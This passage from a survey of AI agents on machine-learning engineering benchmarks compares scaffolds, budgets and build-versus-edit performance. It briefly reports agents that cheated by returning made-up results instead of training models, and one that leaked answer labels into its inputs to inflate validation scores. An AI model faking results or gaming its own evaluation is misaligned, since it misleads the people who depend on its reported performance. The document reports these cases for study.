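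The strict pass mark explains some of the failures. Most runs with a better overall score than the original still missed at least one requirement. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every video and, on average, closer to the result of the full computation, but it failed because of the image quality in two videos. If Mang and colleagues had required only a better average, some of the 16 tasks would look much easier, even with the same code supplied.

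FrontierCS 2 falls between the two kinds of benchmark. As in AutoExperiment, the agent gets a large codebase with part of the code removed, but it has to outperform the missing code rather than reproduce its results. It also gets a score as it works. Even with the codebase and the score, agents failed on a third of the tasks.

### Putting agents and tasks on one scale

Mang and colleagues also estimated how capable each agent is and how hard each task is, using a more detailed version of the statistical model with separate terms for ability and difficulty. For each requirement in a task, such as speed or accuracy, they write the agent's chance of beating the original as

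$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta + u - b$$

where *θ* is the agent's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the requirement. The term *u* describes how much better or worse a particular run went than the agent's ability would suggest. It is the same for all the requirements in a run, so a run that goes badly on speed will tend to go badly on accuracy too. A pass means beating the original on all of them at once.

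The model also uses the difference between the agent's final score and the original's. Without this, two failed runs that met the same requirements would look the same, even if one came much closer to passing.

Mang and colleagues put the results on a scale where ten points equal 1 in log-odds. Zero is the ability of Kimi K2.7, a weaker agent they added for this purpose. A task's difficulty is the ability at which an agent would pass it half the time. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the ability of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent.

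These estimates are rough. The run term *u* has a standard deviation of about 2 in log-odds, or 20 points. Because each agent ran each task only once, the model can't separate an agent's luck from how well the task suited it. Mang and colleagues advise against ranking individual tasks by their estimated difficulty.

The difficulty scale has no term for starter code. Nearly all the tasks supply the same kind of package, so each task's difficulty already reflects any help the repository gave.

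Adding a set of Kaggle competitions to the scale wouldn't solve this. If the competitions came out 15 points harder than the FrontierCS 2 tasks, the difference could be due to the missing code, the subject matter or the medal thresholds.

Adding from-scratch versions of the *same* tasks would be much more informative. The agent would get the paper and an empty directory, with the same judge, requirements and five-hour limit. If a task had a difficulty of 30 points with the repository and 45 without it, an agent would need 15 more points of ability to have an even chance of passing without the repository. The pass mark would be the same in both versions because it comes from the original code, regardless of what the agent starts with.

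Researchers could also create a third version by restoring the deleted code and asking the agent to improve it. Agents would then attempt the same problem from an empty directory, from a program with a missing part, and from a working solution. Comparing the results would separate the benefit of the surrounding code from the benefit of having a solution to improve. This wouldn't work for every task, since one involves vLLM, a large program for running language models that nobody would expect an agent to rewrite in five hours. Researchers would also need many sets of matched versions, because the estimates for single tasks are so uncertain.

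### How much of the gap could difficulty explain?

Claude 3 Opus's 37.5% on MLAgentBench and o1-preview's 16.9% on MLE-bench differ by 1.1 in log-odds. At 0.6 per doubling of task length, MLE-bench tasks would have to be about three and a half times as long as MLAgentBench tasks to explain that gap. The required ratio is probably higher, because o1-preview is a stronger model than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is newer than Claude 3 Opus, won medals in 7.6% of its MLE-bench attempts. If Claude 3 Opus would have done no better, the gap is at least 2.0, and the tasks would have to be about ten times as long.

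A tenfold difference in how long the tasks take people is quite plausible. Nobody has timed people on MLAgentBench, but improving a basic script by 10% might often take an hour or less. A sensible solution to a typical MLE-bench competition takes an engineer several hours, and a medal usually takes much longer. Difficulty could therefore account for the whole gap between the two scores, even if agents have no special weakness at building systems from scratch.

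But some of that difficulty comes from the missing code. An MLAgentBench task is short partly because someone has already written the data loading, the training loop and the part that saves the predictions. We can't tell from human hours how much of the difference comes from this supplied code and how much comes from the easier goal of a 10% improvement rather than a medal. Results from the harder suites suggest that the goal matters a great deal, since GPT-5 rarely beat a strong method even when it had that method's code. These results don't rule out a large benefit from starter code, because none of the agents attempted the same problems without it.

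## How much of the difference comes from scaffolds and budgets?

The launch scores came from different scaffolds and budgets as well as different tasks. On MLAgentBench, Claude 3 Opus used the benchmark's own fairly simple scaffold, while on MLE-bench, o1-preview used AIDE, a search program that ran for up to 24 hours. If changing the scaffold can move a score by as much as the gap between the two benchmarks, that gap may have little to do with whether the agent was improving supplied code or building from scratch.

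### How AIDE turns building into editing

AIDE stores every program it produces in a tree. *AIDE* (2025), the paper that describes the scaffold, calls each program a solution and puts an empty solution, *s*₀, at the root. At each step, a search policy *π* picks one solution from the tree *T* to work on, and a summary *Σ* lists what earlier attempts tried and how they scored. The language model then writes a new solution:

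$$s_{\text{new}} = \Gamma(\pi(T), \Sigma(T))$$

Here *Γ* is the coding step. AIDE runs the new program, records the score and adds the program to the tree.

If the policy picks the empty root, the model writes a complete program from scratch (a draft step). If it picks an existing program, the model debugs it if it crashed or tries to improve it if it works. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), which presents a tool for studying AIDE's runs, counts a program as working if it runs and produces a value for the target metric. AIDE starts with several drafts, repairs those that fail, improves the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out.

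Chan and colleagues let AIDE produce up to 500 programs per competition on MLE-bench. AIDE writes only the drafts from scratch. Once a draft works, the task becomes editing, and a medal won late in a run may depend on code that the agent has revised dozens of times. The 16.9% medal rate therefore reflects both building and editing.

Like starter code, AIDE gives the agent a score to improve and, once one program works, a result to fall back on. Chan and colleagues modified AIDE to count a program as failed if it didn't write a submission file, and to check for a valid file when choosing the best program. But the scores came from the agent's own evaluation, and a badly designed evaluation could misdirect the whole search.

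Another search scaffold, mle-solver, can switch between building and editing many times in a single run. Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Agent Laboratory*. It also starts with an empty file, and it keeps a small pool of the best programs so far. At each step, the model either replaces a range of lines in one of these programs or writes a whole new file. When a program fails, the model gets three tries to repair it. Schmidgall and colleagues report that mle-solver won more medals than AIDE on a subset of MLE-bench.

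### GPT-4o in three scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench in AIDE and in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB. The hardware and 24-hour limit were the same in all three. The last column is the medal rate divided by the rate of valid submissions.

| Scaffold | Valid submission | Better than the median human entry | Medal | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
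| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The difference between AIDE and MLAB is about 2.5 in log-odds. This figure is rough because MLAB's 0.8% of 225 attempts is only about two medals, but one more medal would still leave a difference of just under 2. Invalid submissions explain little of the difference, since MLAB produced valid submissions almost as often as AIDE did, but they were much worse.

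One reason is that MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early. Chan and colleagues had tried to prevent this in MLAB by rewording the description of the tool that ends a run, so that the model would use it only after exhausting every way to improve. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which left little room in the model's context window for the work itself.

Huang and colleagues built the MLAB agent for MLAgentBench, but it has also been run on MLE-bench, so the same scaffold has been used on both kinds of suite. With MLAB, Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 37.5% of runs on MLAgentBench, and GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of attempts on MLE-bench, a gap of 4.3 in log-odds. The gap shrinks to 1.8 if we use GPT-4o's MLE-bench result with the AIDE scaffold instead.

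The launch comparison therefore gave the from-scratch suite, MLE-bench, the better scaffold, so poor agent tools cannot explain why it looked hard. The gap would have been wider if both suites had used MLAB.

We can't attribute MLAB's failure to the lack of starter code, because the pass marks and the models also differ, and a scaffold designed for short scripts may handle large datasets poorly even with a baseline. To separate these explanations, we'd need AIDE's success rate on MLAgentBench with the same model. If AIDE also raised the log-odds of success by 2.5 there, the success rate would rise from 37.5% to about 88%, and we could say that search helps equally on both kinds of task. A much smaller increase would suggest that AIDE's loop partly makes up for the missing code.

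### The scaffold that reversed PaperBench's ranking

In PaperBench's main setup, BasicAgent, the model uses tools in a loop until it decides it has finished or time runs out. Starace and colleagues noticed that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, believing either that the replication was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. They then built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop early and tells the model to work in small steps.

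| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Claude went from leading by 7.8 points to trailing by 8.3, so the two columns support opposite conclusions about which model is better at building from a paper.

Claude rarely stopped early, so it had less to gain from a rule against stopping. That explains why its score didn't rise, but not why it fell by five points. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's reasoning models better. They also suspect that Claude would beat o1's 24.4% if the only change to BasicAgent were that it couldn't stop early. They didn't run that version, so the effect of the prompts can't be separated from the effect of the rule.

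Giving o1 more time made much less difference than changing its scaffold. With IterativeAgent, increasing the time from 12 hours to 36 raised its score by 1.6 points, to 26.0%.

### Scaffolds matter with starter code too

DeltaML-Bench, which supplies the code of published papers, suggests that scaffolds matter no less when the agent starts with working code. Moukpe and colleagues compared Modular, a plain tool-using scaffold they adapted from the one METR used for RE-Bench, with ARG, their own search scaffold. ARG explores a tree of solutions, develops several promising ones in parallel, and analyses failures before trying to fix them. A run succeeds if it beats the published result.

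| Model | Four runs of up to 6 hours: Modular | Four runs of up to 6 hours: ARG | Two runs of up to 12 hours: Modular | Two runs of up to 12 hours: ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.4% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 19.8% |

With six-hour runs, ARG raised the log-odds of success compared with Modular by 1.6 for GPT-5 but only 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking reversed here as well, with Claude far ahead in Modular and GPT-5 slightly ahead in ARG. With twelve-hour runs, Claude did slightly worse in ARG than in Modular, by only three runs out of 96.

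On MLE-bench, the weaker scaffolds stopped too soon. Stopping early can't explain GPT-5's weaker results in Modular, where it worked for an average of 4.2 hours per six-hour run, compared with 2.4 hours in ARG. It also used slightly more tokens in Modular (11.2 million against 10.3 million). ARG seems to have made better use of a similar budget. Moukpe and colleagues didn't remove ARG's parts one at a time, so we don't know which ones helped.

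Claude's results in ARG look more like a problem of stopping early. A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it, and Claude's average run fell from 1.7 hours to 0.8 when the limit rose from six hours to twelve.

GPT-5 had 24 hours per task in ARG, split into either four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs. The longer runs had a higher success rate (49.0% against 33.9%), but the shorter runs beat the published result at least once on more of the tasks (62.5% against 56.2%).

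Some agents also cheated, for instance by returning made-up results instead of training a model. Moukpe and colleagues flagged roughly a tenth to a half of the runs in Modular, depending on the model and time limit, and none in ARG. A benchmark that accepted these results would report inflated scores for the plain scaffold.

### Repeated attempts and longer runs

Letting an agent try again is the simplest way to spend a larger budget. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues estimated how often an agent would win at least one medal in *k* attempts at a competition. If it won medals in *c* of *n* recorded runs, the estimate is

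$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all the competitions. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from the *n* include no medal. With 16 runs and two medals, for example, eight runs drawn at random have a 77% chance of including at least one of the two.

o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about what o1-preview managed in one. The gain from eight attempts is 0.9 in log-odds, which almost closes the gap to the 37.5% on MLAgentBench.

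Repeated attempts helped o1-preview less than they would have if its failures were mostly bad luck. If it had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would win at least one medal in 77% of them. It actually won medals in 34.1%, which means it kept failing at the same competitions.

The estimate also favors the agent, because it counts a competition as won if any of the eight attempts earns a medal. In a real competition, the agent would have to choose which attempt to submit without seeing the test scores.

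Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a single 100-hour run per competition and raised the limit on programs tenfold. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. With six separate 24-hour attempts, 144 hours in total, the rate reached 17.0%, so starting over may be a better use of time than continuing, at least if somebody can pick out the best result. Hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU and 10.2% with two, and in the logs Chan and colleagues read, it never tried to use the second GPU.

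MLE-bench's headline figure averages single attempts, whereas Google DeepMind's RE-Bench scores and those on MLRC-Bench mostly come from the best of several attempts. RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench both supply code, so comparing their scores directly with MLE-bench's would make agents look better at editing code just because only their best attempts were counted.

### Do strong models still need an elaborate scaffold?

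*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with models newer than GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5. It used 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of medium length, and gave every agent 24 hours on one A100 GPU.

Their baseline, Malena, is a single long session in which the model can read and write files and run commands. When the model ends its turn, the scaffold tells it how much time is left and asks it to continue. They compared Malena with four published scaffolds. MLEvolve is the closest to AIDE, with a tree of programs that the model drafts, debugs and improves in separate calls. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and tests each one in its own copy of the code. AiScientist works in sequence, with written logs and helper agents, and ScienceFlow runs several workers in parallel. The table shows medal rates for the submission that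 each agent chose itself:

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | Not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | Not tested | 20.0% | 22.2% | Not tested |

No published scaffold did significantly better than Malena with the three stronger models. MLEvolve produced better predictions than Malena on average only with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, and even there the difference in medals could be due to chance. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate scaffolds add little once a model can work well on its own.

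Scaffolds can still matter. GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of attempts in one scaffold and 24.4% in another, a difference of 1.6 in log-odds, as large as the effect of ARG on GPT-5. Part of that difference arose because agents didn't always submit their best solution. If they had, the rates would have been 65.0% and 40.0%, a difference of about 1.0 in log-odds.

A poor setting can hurt performance just as much. On a set of ten competitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash in MLEvolve won no medals when it reasoned at maximum length, but won them in 25% of attempts at medium length. The shorter reasoning let it test more than three times as many programs in the same 24 hours. In Malena, even adding a message at four points in the run saying how much time had passed cut GLM 5.2's medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%.

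The largest improvement that Brilliantov and colleagues measured came from letting the model use files and commands directly, rather than using AIDE's method of having it write a whole script in one reply and sending back the error message if the script crashed. AIDE's design beat general-purpose scaffolds in 2024 but looks outdated now. However, Malena still keeps the model working until the time is up, as AIDE did, and that may have been a large part of AIDE's advantage.

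Search strategy mattered much less. Brilliantov and colleagues compared a scaffold that always revises the latest solution with one that starts from an empty directory every time, each with 24 hours in total. The medal rate was 4.2 percentage points lower with fresh starts, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.2 points lower to 2.9 points higher. If agents were much better at editing than at building, we'd expect revision to have a clearer advantage. But each fresh start could last up to six hours, so it also included plenty of debugging and revision.

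Another of their experiments comes close to a test of starter code. They had GLM 5.2 write a simple baseline with a careful evaluation, then start each later attempt from that baseline. The control condition used independent attempts from an empty directory, again for 12 hours in total. They measured the average share of human entries that a submission beat:

| Starting point | Submission the agent chose | Best submission |
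|---|---|---|
| Empty directory | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| The agent's own simple baseline | 61.2% | 63.3% |

The baseline made it easier to pick a good submission, probably because all the attempts used the same evaluation. It also lowered the quality of the best submission, perhaps by narrowing the range of methods the agent tried, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Writing the baseline used up some of the 12 hours, and one written by a human expert might do better.

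These results come only from benchmarks where the agent writes the solution itself, so they don't show whether strong models also need less scaffolding to improve supplied code. The comparison also matched time but not cost. With GLM 5.2, Malena's model calls cost about six times as much per run as AiScientist's, though the GPU cost more than the model calls for both.

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on MLE-Bench Lite, GPT-5.4 won medals in 75.8% of attempts in EvoMaster and 40.9% in Codex, a gap of 1.5 in log-odds with a strong model and equal time limits. This seems to contradict the claim that elaborate scaffolds add little. One possible explanation is that Codex stopped well before the limit, since it has no equivalent of Malena's prompt to continue by default. The two studies also used mostly different competitions, and each group tested its own scaffold. Brilliantov and colleagues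 fixed several faults in the rival scaffolds and tried other settings for some of them, which makes their comparison more convincing, but the disagreement remains.

A small experiment on a different from-scratch task supports the view that strong models are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a published model that designs protein sequences, given training data and either the model's paper or just the abstract. Each language model was run in a basic tool-using loop and in a commercial coding agent. The score is the rebuilt model's accuracy as a percentage of the original's. Switching scaffolds changed the score by at most 1.6 points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

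Kimi K3, by contrast, scored 71.9% in the basic loop and zero in Claude Code when given the full paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think it had trouble calling the tools. The problem was probably specific to that setup, because *Frontis-MA1* lists the same model in Claude Code with a 72.7% medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite.

Each combination had only one three-hour attempt, so the small changes for the other two models are weak evidence. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's results ranged from 84.2% to 94.1% across three attempts with the same setup. With that much variation, a real difference of several points between scaffolds could easily have gone unnoticed.

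### Are these effects as large as the gap?

The gap between the launch scores on MLAgentBench and MLE-bench is 1.1 in log-odds. Several changes of scaffold or budget had a larger effect than that with the model and the tasks held fixed:

| Change | Code supplied? | Success or medal rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MLAB to AIDE | No | 0.8% to 8.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands to AIDE | No | 4.4% to 8.7% | 0.7 |
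| GLM 5.2, ScienceFlow to Malena | No | 24.4% to 62.5% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, MLEvolve to Malena | No | 50.0% to 60.0% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, Modular to ARG | Yes | 9.4% to 33.9% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular to ARG | Yes | 24.5% to 30.2% | 0.3 |
| o1-preview, one attempt to eight | No | 16.9% to 34.1% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, 24 hours to 100 | No | 8.7% to 11.8% | 0.3 |

The effects are about as large with supplied code as without it, although only one study in the table supplies code. They also vary a lot from model to model, even when the same two scaffolds are compared. Scaffolds alone could therefore easily produce a gap of 1 between two suites that used different scaffolds.

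However, scaffolds don't explain the gap in the launch scores. Agents scored lower on the from-scratch suite even though they used the scaffold that did better with GPT-4o. They probably also had a larger budget, since Huang and colleagues' early runs with supplied code stopped after 30 or 50 actions. The same may be true of more recent scores. Disarray, which holds the MLE-bench record, combines four models, so a weak scaffold is unlikely to be why its score trails Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on RE-Bench.

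Correcting for scaffolds would widen the gap that task difficulty and missing code have to explain. Suppose that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are about equally capable, and that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. For task length alone to explain GPT-4o's result in AIDE, MLE-bench tasks would have to be about eight times as long as MLAgentBench tasks. To explain its result in MLAB, the scaffold used with both suites, they would have to be about 150 times as long.

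## Within one run, are agents better at the first version or at improving it?

Once an agent building from scratch has a working program, it spends the rest of the run changing that program. A long run therefore tests both building and editing on the same problem, with the same model, scaffold and pass mark. If agents were relatively better at editing, we'd expect them to start slowly and then keep gaining.

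But everyone's progress slows as a program gets better, so a flattening curve is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the agent with people who spend the same number of hours on the same task gives stronger evidence. An agent that edits better than it builds should start behind the people and then catch up.

### People overtook o1 after a day

Starace and colleagues made this comparison on PaperBench. They recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and collected three separate attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week of part-time work, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks. The recorded hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

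o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours, in the scaffold that doesn't let it stop early. It led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and passed o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers where they worked for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their score is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average. In o1's 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, taking the best of its three runs on each paper would raise its average score from 24.4% to 29.8%. A similar gain on the three papers would bring o1 to about 32%, still well behind the people.

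o1 was ahead while both sides were producing a first version, but fell behind when there was more to improve. We'd expect the opposite from an agent that edits better than it builds.

However, o1 may have led early only because a language model reads and types faster than a person. In the later hours, it still had code to build as well as edit, since even after 12 hours it had written less than half of the code that the rubrics require.

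Agents on RE-Bench start with a working solution and spend the whole run improving it. Starace and colleagues note that researchers testing agents on RE-Bench in 2024 had already found the same pattern, with agents ahead early and people ahead later. If o1 had levelled off on PaperBench because agents are bad at building, we wouldn't expect the same pattern on RE-Bench, where the code is supplied, so the common factor seems to be the length of the work.

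Both results come from old models. Nearly every RE-Bench run by Claude Opus 4.6 beats the average score people reached in about eight hours. If people still overtake the best agents on the benchmark, they probably need longer than that to do it.

### Writing code and getting it to work

PaperBench's rubrics also show which part of the work o1 failed at. Its higher score on the code-only version (43.4%, against 24.4% on the full benchmark) might suggest that o1 writes better code when it doesn't have to run any experiments. But on the full benchmark, its score on the code requirements alone was 43.3%, almost exactly the same. The gap comes from the other requirements, which o1 failed almost completely:

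| | Code is correct | Code runs | Results match the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, allowed to stop early | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, 12 hours without stopping | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, 36 hours without stopping | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed to stop early | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 hours without stopping | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| People, best of three attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

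On PaperBench, a scaffold that stopped o1 from finishing early moved it ahead of Claude. o1's score for correct code more than doubled, but its score for running that code didn't improve.

With another 24 hours, o1 wrote no more correct code than before, but its score for running code rose from 4.5% to 7.4% and it matched a few of the papers' results. This looks like slow progress at debugging, although the rise in that score is small enough to be chance.

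The people's scores also fall steeply from left to right, so getting a replication to run is hard for people too. Their score for running code is 28% of their score for correct code. For o1, the ratio is 10% after 12 hours and 17% after 36. These ratios are rough, because the requirements in each column cover different steps and carry different weights.

The scores for correct code are also less reliable than the others. The judge model assigns them by reading the code. Starace and colleagues compared its grades with those of human experts using F1, which penalizes both wrong passes and wrong failures and has a perfect score of 1. The judge scored 0.94 on requirements about results but only 0.72 on requirements about code. Some code it passed may contain bugs that would have appeared when the code ran.

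Starace and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents were good at writing plans but often failed to carry them out, and that none planned well for the limited time.

Low scores on PaperBench are therefore poor evidence that agents can't write code from scratch. The agents wrote a lot of code but then failed to connect the parts, run them and fix what broke. Those later steps are work on existing code, even though the agents wrote it themselves.

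It also suggests why supplied code could help so much. A working baseline has already been through this stage, so the agent can skip the work that o1 did worst. An agent could score higher on tasks with supplied code without being any better at editing.

Newer agents write much more of the code. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the EvoMaster scaffold with GPT-5.4 scored 74.4% on the code-only version of PaperBench, about the same as the 72.4% that the people scored on their three papers. That version doesn't run the code, so the score doesn't show whether newer agents have also become better at getting a replication to work.

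### How often does a change help?

Chan and colleagues graded AIDE's best program every hour during GPT-4o's 100-hour runs on MLE-bench. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and won others more slowly after that. Its medal rate in standard 24-hour runs was about three quarters of the 11.8% it reached after 100 hours.

The number of medals sometimes went down. AIDE picks its best program using its own evaluation, so it could drop a program that would have won a medal in favor of a worse one. The medal count also doesn't include gains that don't cross the bronze threshold.

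FML-bench gives a more detailed picture. Zou and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in six search scaffolds on its 18 tasks, all of which supply working code. A run had 100 steps, and each step was one run of the task's validation experiment. These are averages over three runs per task:

| Scaffold | First step that beat the supplied code | Step with the best result | Share of the total gain made in the second half |
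|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 9 | 91 | 19% |
| AIDE | 11 | 79 | 12% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 13 | 49 | 11% |
| OpenEvolve | 15 | 71 | 22% |
| AIRA | 16 | 72 | 32% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 16 | 74 | 30% |

If the 100 steps were unrelated attempts of the same average quality, the best one would come at about step 50 on average. The AI Scientist v1 is close to this, with an average of 49. It lists its ideas at the beginning and tests each one separately, so later ideas don't benefit from earlier results. The other five scaffolds use earlier results, and they found their best programs much later, between steps 71 and 91.

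GPT-5.4 kept improving the code late in the run, but mostly by small amounts. AIDE found its best program at around step 79, yet made only 12% of its gain after step 50. With steady progress, half of the gain would have come in the second half of the run, and no scaffold came near that.

GPT-5.4 needed an average of 9 to 16 experiments to make even its first improvement on the supplied code. Depending on the scaffold, 11% to 27% of all steps crashed, ran out of time or broke one of the task's rules. On one privacy task, three of the six scaffolds did not beat the supplied code in any run.

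Runs that beat the supplied code early tended to finish with higher scores, while the share of the gain made in the second half of the run was almost unrelated to the final score. An early gain may not cause a high final score, since some baselines are easy to improve, which would produce both.

Search on from-scratch tasks follows a similar pattern. *Frontis-MA1* reports how often each kind of step helped when a 35-billion-parameter model, trained for this kind of work, attempted the 22 competitions of MLE-Bench Lite. It ran three times on each competition, for 12 hours each time, in two scaffolds. The model could draft, debug or improve a program, or combine two earlier programs into a new one.

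| | AIRA-Evo scaffold | OpenMLE-Evo scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 3,430 | 3,004 |
| New best scores after the first valid program | 229 | 246 |
| Improve steps that set a new best | 44 of 931 (4.7%) | 72 of 769 (9.4%) |
| All other steps that set a new best, by subtraction | 185 of 2,499 (7.4%) | 174 of 2,235 (7.8%) |

More than 90% of the improve steps failed to beat the best program so far. In the older scaffold, AIRA-Evo, improve steps succeeded less often than the other steps. This doesn't show that drafting worked better than editing, because the other steps also include repairs and combinations. A repair can produce a new best program by fixing a promising one that crashed.

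The number of new bests is also surprisingly close to what we'd expect from unrelated attempts. If *n* programs are equally good on average and unrelated to each other, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of new bests after the first program is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

An AIRA-Evo run tested about 52 programs, which gives a sum of 3.5, and the actual average was also 3.5. A typical OpenMLE-Evo run tested 46 programs, which gives a sum of 3.4, and the actual average was 3.7. Programs that crash can't set a new best, so a fair comparison would use a somewhat lower sum, about 2.9 if half of the 52 crashed.

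The search therefore set new bests only a little more often than a series of fresh attempts would have. It could still have reached better programs, because a change to the best program starts from a higher level than a new draft, and the count of new bests doesn't include the size of each gain. But the small difference is consistent with the results of Brilliantov and colleagues, who saw no clear advantage for constant revision over fresh starts.

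The success rates of draft and improve steps aren't directly comparable, because a draft succeeds if it runs, while an improve step has to beat the best program so far. Beating it gets harder every time the agent succeeds. A poor first draft is easier to beat, so an agent that starts with one would look better at improving code.

### When an improvement isn't real

Some of the gains in these curves may also be false. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that edits its solution in an unusually systematic way. It searches the web for suitable models, writes a short program for each and merges the best into a first solution. It then switches off or changes parts of that solution one at a time to find which part matters most. It tries several new versions of only that part, keeps the best one if it raises the score, and moves on to another part.

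The largest reductions in error, averaged over the 22 competitions of MLE-Bench Lite, came in the early rounds. Nam and colleagues think this is because the scaffold works on the most influential parts first, but ordinary diminishing returns would produce a similar pattern.

The curve shows the agent's own validation score, and it can't go down because the scaffold keeps only changes that raise this score. In one beginners' competition, to predict which passengers disappeared from a fictional spaceship, the agent changed its program to calculate some of the inputs from the correct answers. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its accuracy on the test data, where the answers aren't available, fell from 80.3% to 73.4%.

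Nam and colleagues added a checker that looks for this kind of mistake before the program runs. An agent that starts with a sound evaluation script has fewer chances to make the mistake, so this is another way supplied code can help even if the agent is no better at editing code than at writing it from scratch. The problem doesn't always occur. When the model trained for *Frontis-MA1* ran in an extended version of OpenMLE-Evo, validation scores implied that the programs chosen by validation score would win medals in 68.2% of cases, and they actually won medals in 71.2%.

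### Small edits or a new approach

An agent's first version can also limit what it finds later. Nam and colleagues observed that AIDE mostly used ResNet, a type of network from 2015, for image classification, while MLE-STAR looked up newer types and started from those. When both agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash, AIDE won medals in 25.8% of attempts and MLE-STAR in 37.9%, without counting the gains from MLE-STAR's later step of combining several solutions. A better starting point could explain much of the difference, but MLE-STAR also edits differently, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

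*Frontis-MA1* gives two examples of what can happen after a weak start. In a competition on predicting material properties, the first draft in AIRA-Evo crashed, and the model repaired the same program seven times in a row. In OpenMLE-Evo, it combined two programs, one with better physics and one that could read irregular data files, and ended with an 11.3% lower error on the test data.

The other example is a competition on identifying plants from their leaves. The error measure here is log loss, which punishes confident wrong answers:

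| Program tested | Main change | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repair: the program runs correctly | 0.446 |
| 4 | Repair: image model works reliably | 0.237 |
| 11 | Adds measurements of leaf shape and texture | 0.175 |
| 15 | Combines two earlier programs | 0.131 |
| 29 | Combines two again | 0.083 |
| 45 | Replaces the image model with a newer type | 0.030 |

The last change, made after about 40 programs, cut the error by almost two thirds. Measured by the share of human competitors that the program would have beaten on validation, 85% of the improvement came after the two repairs, so the model kept finding useful changes well after its first working version. But the researchers picked this example to show their system at its best, and three other models in the same scaffold failed to win a medal in this competition.

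In the change that helped most, the agent kept the data handling and the leaf measurements but replaced the central part of the program. This is closer to writing a new first version than to editing the existing one.

Zou and colleagues found something similar with supplied code. Their simplest scaffold, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and undoes it unless the score goes up. It ranked first on tasks where small changes often help, but sixth on tasks where they rarely do. They then built a scaffold that starts the same way but develops several different programs in parallel once progress stalls. Its average improvement was 0.208 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores, compared with 0.192 for Autoresearch and 0.193 for the best of the other five scaffolds.

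That is a small gain, and they designed the new scaffold after seeing results on the same 18 tasks. They also measured how far each agent's code moved from the supplied code. Runs that moved further did slightly better, but the rank correlation was only 0.12. If supplied code holds agents back by keeping them close to the original design, the effect on these tasks is weak.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, built the choice between small edits and new directions into the search itself. Before running an experiment, a language model compares the proposed changes with each other, and the program gives each proposal a score:

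$$V = \frac{g + \beta\,i + \gamma\,e}{1 + \beta + \gamma}$$

Here *g* is the expected immediate gain, *i* is how much the agent would learn from the result about what to try next, and *e* is the value of the further experiments the change would make possible. The weights *β* and *γ* change during the run, depending on recent progress and the remaining budget.

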